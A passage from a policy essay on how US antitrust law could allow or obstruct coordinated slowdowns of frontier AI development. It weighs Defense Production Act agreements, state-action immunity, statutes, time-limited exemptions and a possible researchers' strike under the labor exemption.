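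Embedded evaluators alone would not solve the problem of control. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it. He doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they work beside Anthropic's staff for much lower pay and may later want jobs there. If the company paid them as well as its own engineers, they would have a different reason not to offend it. A public agency could hire the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all frontier labs, which would at least remove their direct dependence on the company they evaluate.

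Paul's idea that the public should get something in return for coordination rights applies strongly to AI labs. The Schiff-Banks bill requires too little by that standard, because the labs would only have to send the Justice Department a secret notice before slowing down. California requires a state board to approve a contract for drivers who may earn less than the minimum wage, so it would be odd to require less of companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

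The Defense Production Act comes closer. Before labs could carry out a slowdown agreement under it, a government sponsor would have to certify that the agreement was necessary, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose. The labs would then have a defense against both government and private antitrust suits. The law already exists, but the administration would have to want such an agreement, and it has dismissed the labs' request for an exemption.

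Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The obvious way is state-action immunity. In *Parker v. Brown*, the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins the state's growers could put on the market, even though more than 90 percent of those raisins left the state. California could perhaps authorize an AI slowdown in the same way, although most of the affected customers live elsewhere.

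The state would also have to supervise the slowdown closely. The title insurers in *Ticor* lost their immunity because state officials had not really examined their rates, and examining a frontier model is much harder than examining rates. Congress could also override the state. Teachout reports that AI companies have been pushing for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which might close off their own quickest legal route to a pact.

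### A law in place of a pact

If a statute requires every lab to stop when its models reach a dangerous threshold, the labs are not conspiring when they stop. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution. It would also bind a lab that refused to join a pact, which matters because one holdout can undo a voluntary slowdown. Because the duty would not depend on an agreement, the labs would have less reason to meet and discuss their plans.

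But a law does not automatically take away the cartel's gain. If Congress only capped sales at 40 units in the example, sellers would still charge $60 and keep $1,600. Congress could recover that gain by charging sellers $40 per unit or auctioning the right to sell. Similarly, a statute that limited the pace of AI development could save the leading labs billions of dollars in computing costs, as a pact would. Neo-Brandeisians would have reason to ask for a tax on those savings or a requirement that the labs spend them on safety research.

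If Congress passes a law, it should also replace any existing pact, because adding a new limit without adjusting for the pact can cut output too far. For example, if sellers have already formed a cartel and the government then charges them $40 per unit, they will cut output from 40 units to 20, half the best level.

The obvious objection is that legislation may come too late. Amodei warned in September 2026 about the next 6 to 12 months. The Just Security article takes cybersecurity as its model for AI legislation. In April 2014 the federal agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress turned that policy into a statute 20 months later, in December 2015. If an AI law took as long from September 2026, it would pass in May 2028, well after the period Amodei warned about.

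But an antitrust exemption also requires legislation. The Schiff-Banks bill has been before Congress since July 2026, and supporters apparently failed to attach an exemption to the defense bill. Urgency is therefore a better reason to use existing options than to wait for an exemption. Those options include a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a state program and steps that each lab takes alone. Singh points out that the Justice Department quickly issued business review letters to medical suppliers during the pandemic. A letter for the labs would not stop private lawsuits, but it would involve officials in the discussions and give the labs some guidance on what they could discuss.

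An exemption could still be easier to pass than a full safety law, because Congress would not have to create an agency, write technical standards or fund inspectors. If lawmakers took that route, neo-Brandeisians would have good reason to insist on public approval and an early expiry date. Felstead suggests something close to this. An existing statute reduces the antitrust risk of joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. He would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

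Australia's emergency exemption for supply disruptions is similar. It required a minister's declaration and ends on a fixed date. Permission for a slowdown might last six months at a time and continue only if a public body renewed it after reviewing new test results. The labs would still be a powerful group coordinating for a public purpose, but they would not set the terms themselves.

### The labs' employees

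Employees, as well as executives, could slow the labs down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

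The statement was a petition to the government, and competitors may lobby the government together. The plaintiffs in *Buist* nevertheless cite it as an early part of the alleged conspiracy, according to Vanderpool (2026). They can use it to argue that the labs' leaders were already discussing a slowdown in July, but it is weak evidence that anyone agreed to one.

The employees would need the labor exemption if they went further and refused to work. Suppose researchers at four labs form a union and announce that they will stop training new models until each lab guarantees certain safeguards. Their strike would delay the same models as a pact among the labs would, and customers would lose the same products. Yet antitrust law might allow the strike and prohibit the pact.

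The labor exemption would apply only if the dispute concerned terms or conditions of employment, and a lab would say that the researchers were trying to control its products. A political motive does not necessarily rule out the exemption. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), dockworkers refused to load cargo for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court treated their quarrel with their employer as a labor dispute despite its political cause. But that case involved a union contract with a no-strike clause, so it does not settle what would happen at a lab without a union.

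The researchers would have a stronger legal case if their demands were closely related to their own work. A union could demand that a human researcher supervise every training run, or that the lab not replace its staff with AI systems that design their successors. These are familiar demands about workloads and job losses, but meeting them would also slow recursive self-improvement. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court protected a butchers' union that had got Chicago grocers to stop selling fresh meat in the evening. The limit reduced what customers could buy, but it was closely tied to the butchers' working hours.

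The exemption protects a labor organization that acts in its own interest, so the researchers might do better to argue that they want to keep their jobs than that they want to save humanity. Washington's trial lawyers lost after arguing that their boycott would benefit the public.

The union would also have to act independently of the labs' executives. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the July statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Their signatures don't harm a petition, but a labor organization can lose the exemption if it combines with employers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union may seek the same wage from every employer on its own initiative, but may not agree with some employers to impose that wage on others. Researchers could probably ask Anthropic and OpenAI for the same safeguards. But if the union promised Anthropic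 that it would force them on OpenAI, the union and Anthropic could both face an antitrust suit.

The neo-Brandeisian principles support the researchers more than they support the labs, though the researchers are not weak in the usual sense, since they are well paid. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and top engineers at its competitors can earn far more. But a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe has very little power alone. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and the labs kept racing. If researchers refused together, they would offset their employer's control over what to build and spread that control beyond a handful of chief executives.

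Public accountability is a harder test for the researchers to meet. Nobody elected them, and many probably own shares whose value depends on their employer's success. A strike that halted useful medical research along with dangerous experiments would hurt people who had no say in it. The law generally accepts that risk when nurses or dockworkers strike, partly because strikers give up their pay.

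Antitrust protection would not keep the researchers from losing their jobs. Federal labor law generally bars companies from firing employees for striking over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and it is much less certain to protect protests over a company's products. The researchers' bargaining power may also be shrinking. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were already writing most of the code it added to its own software. Because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, researchers who want to slow the automation of AI research may have to act before it goes much further.
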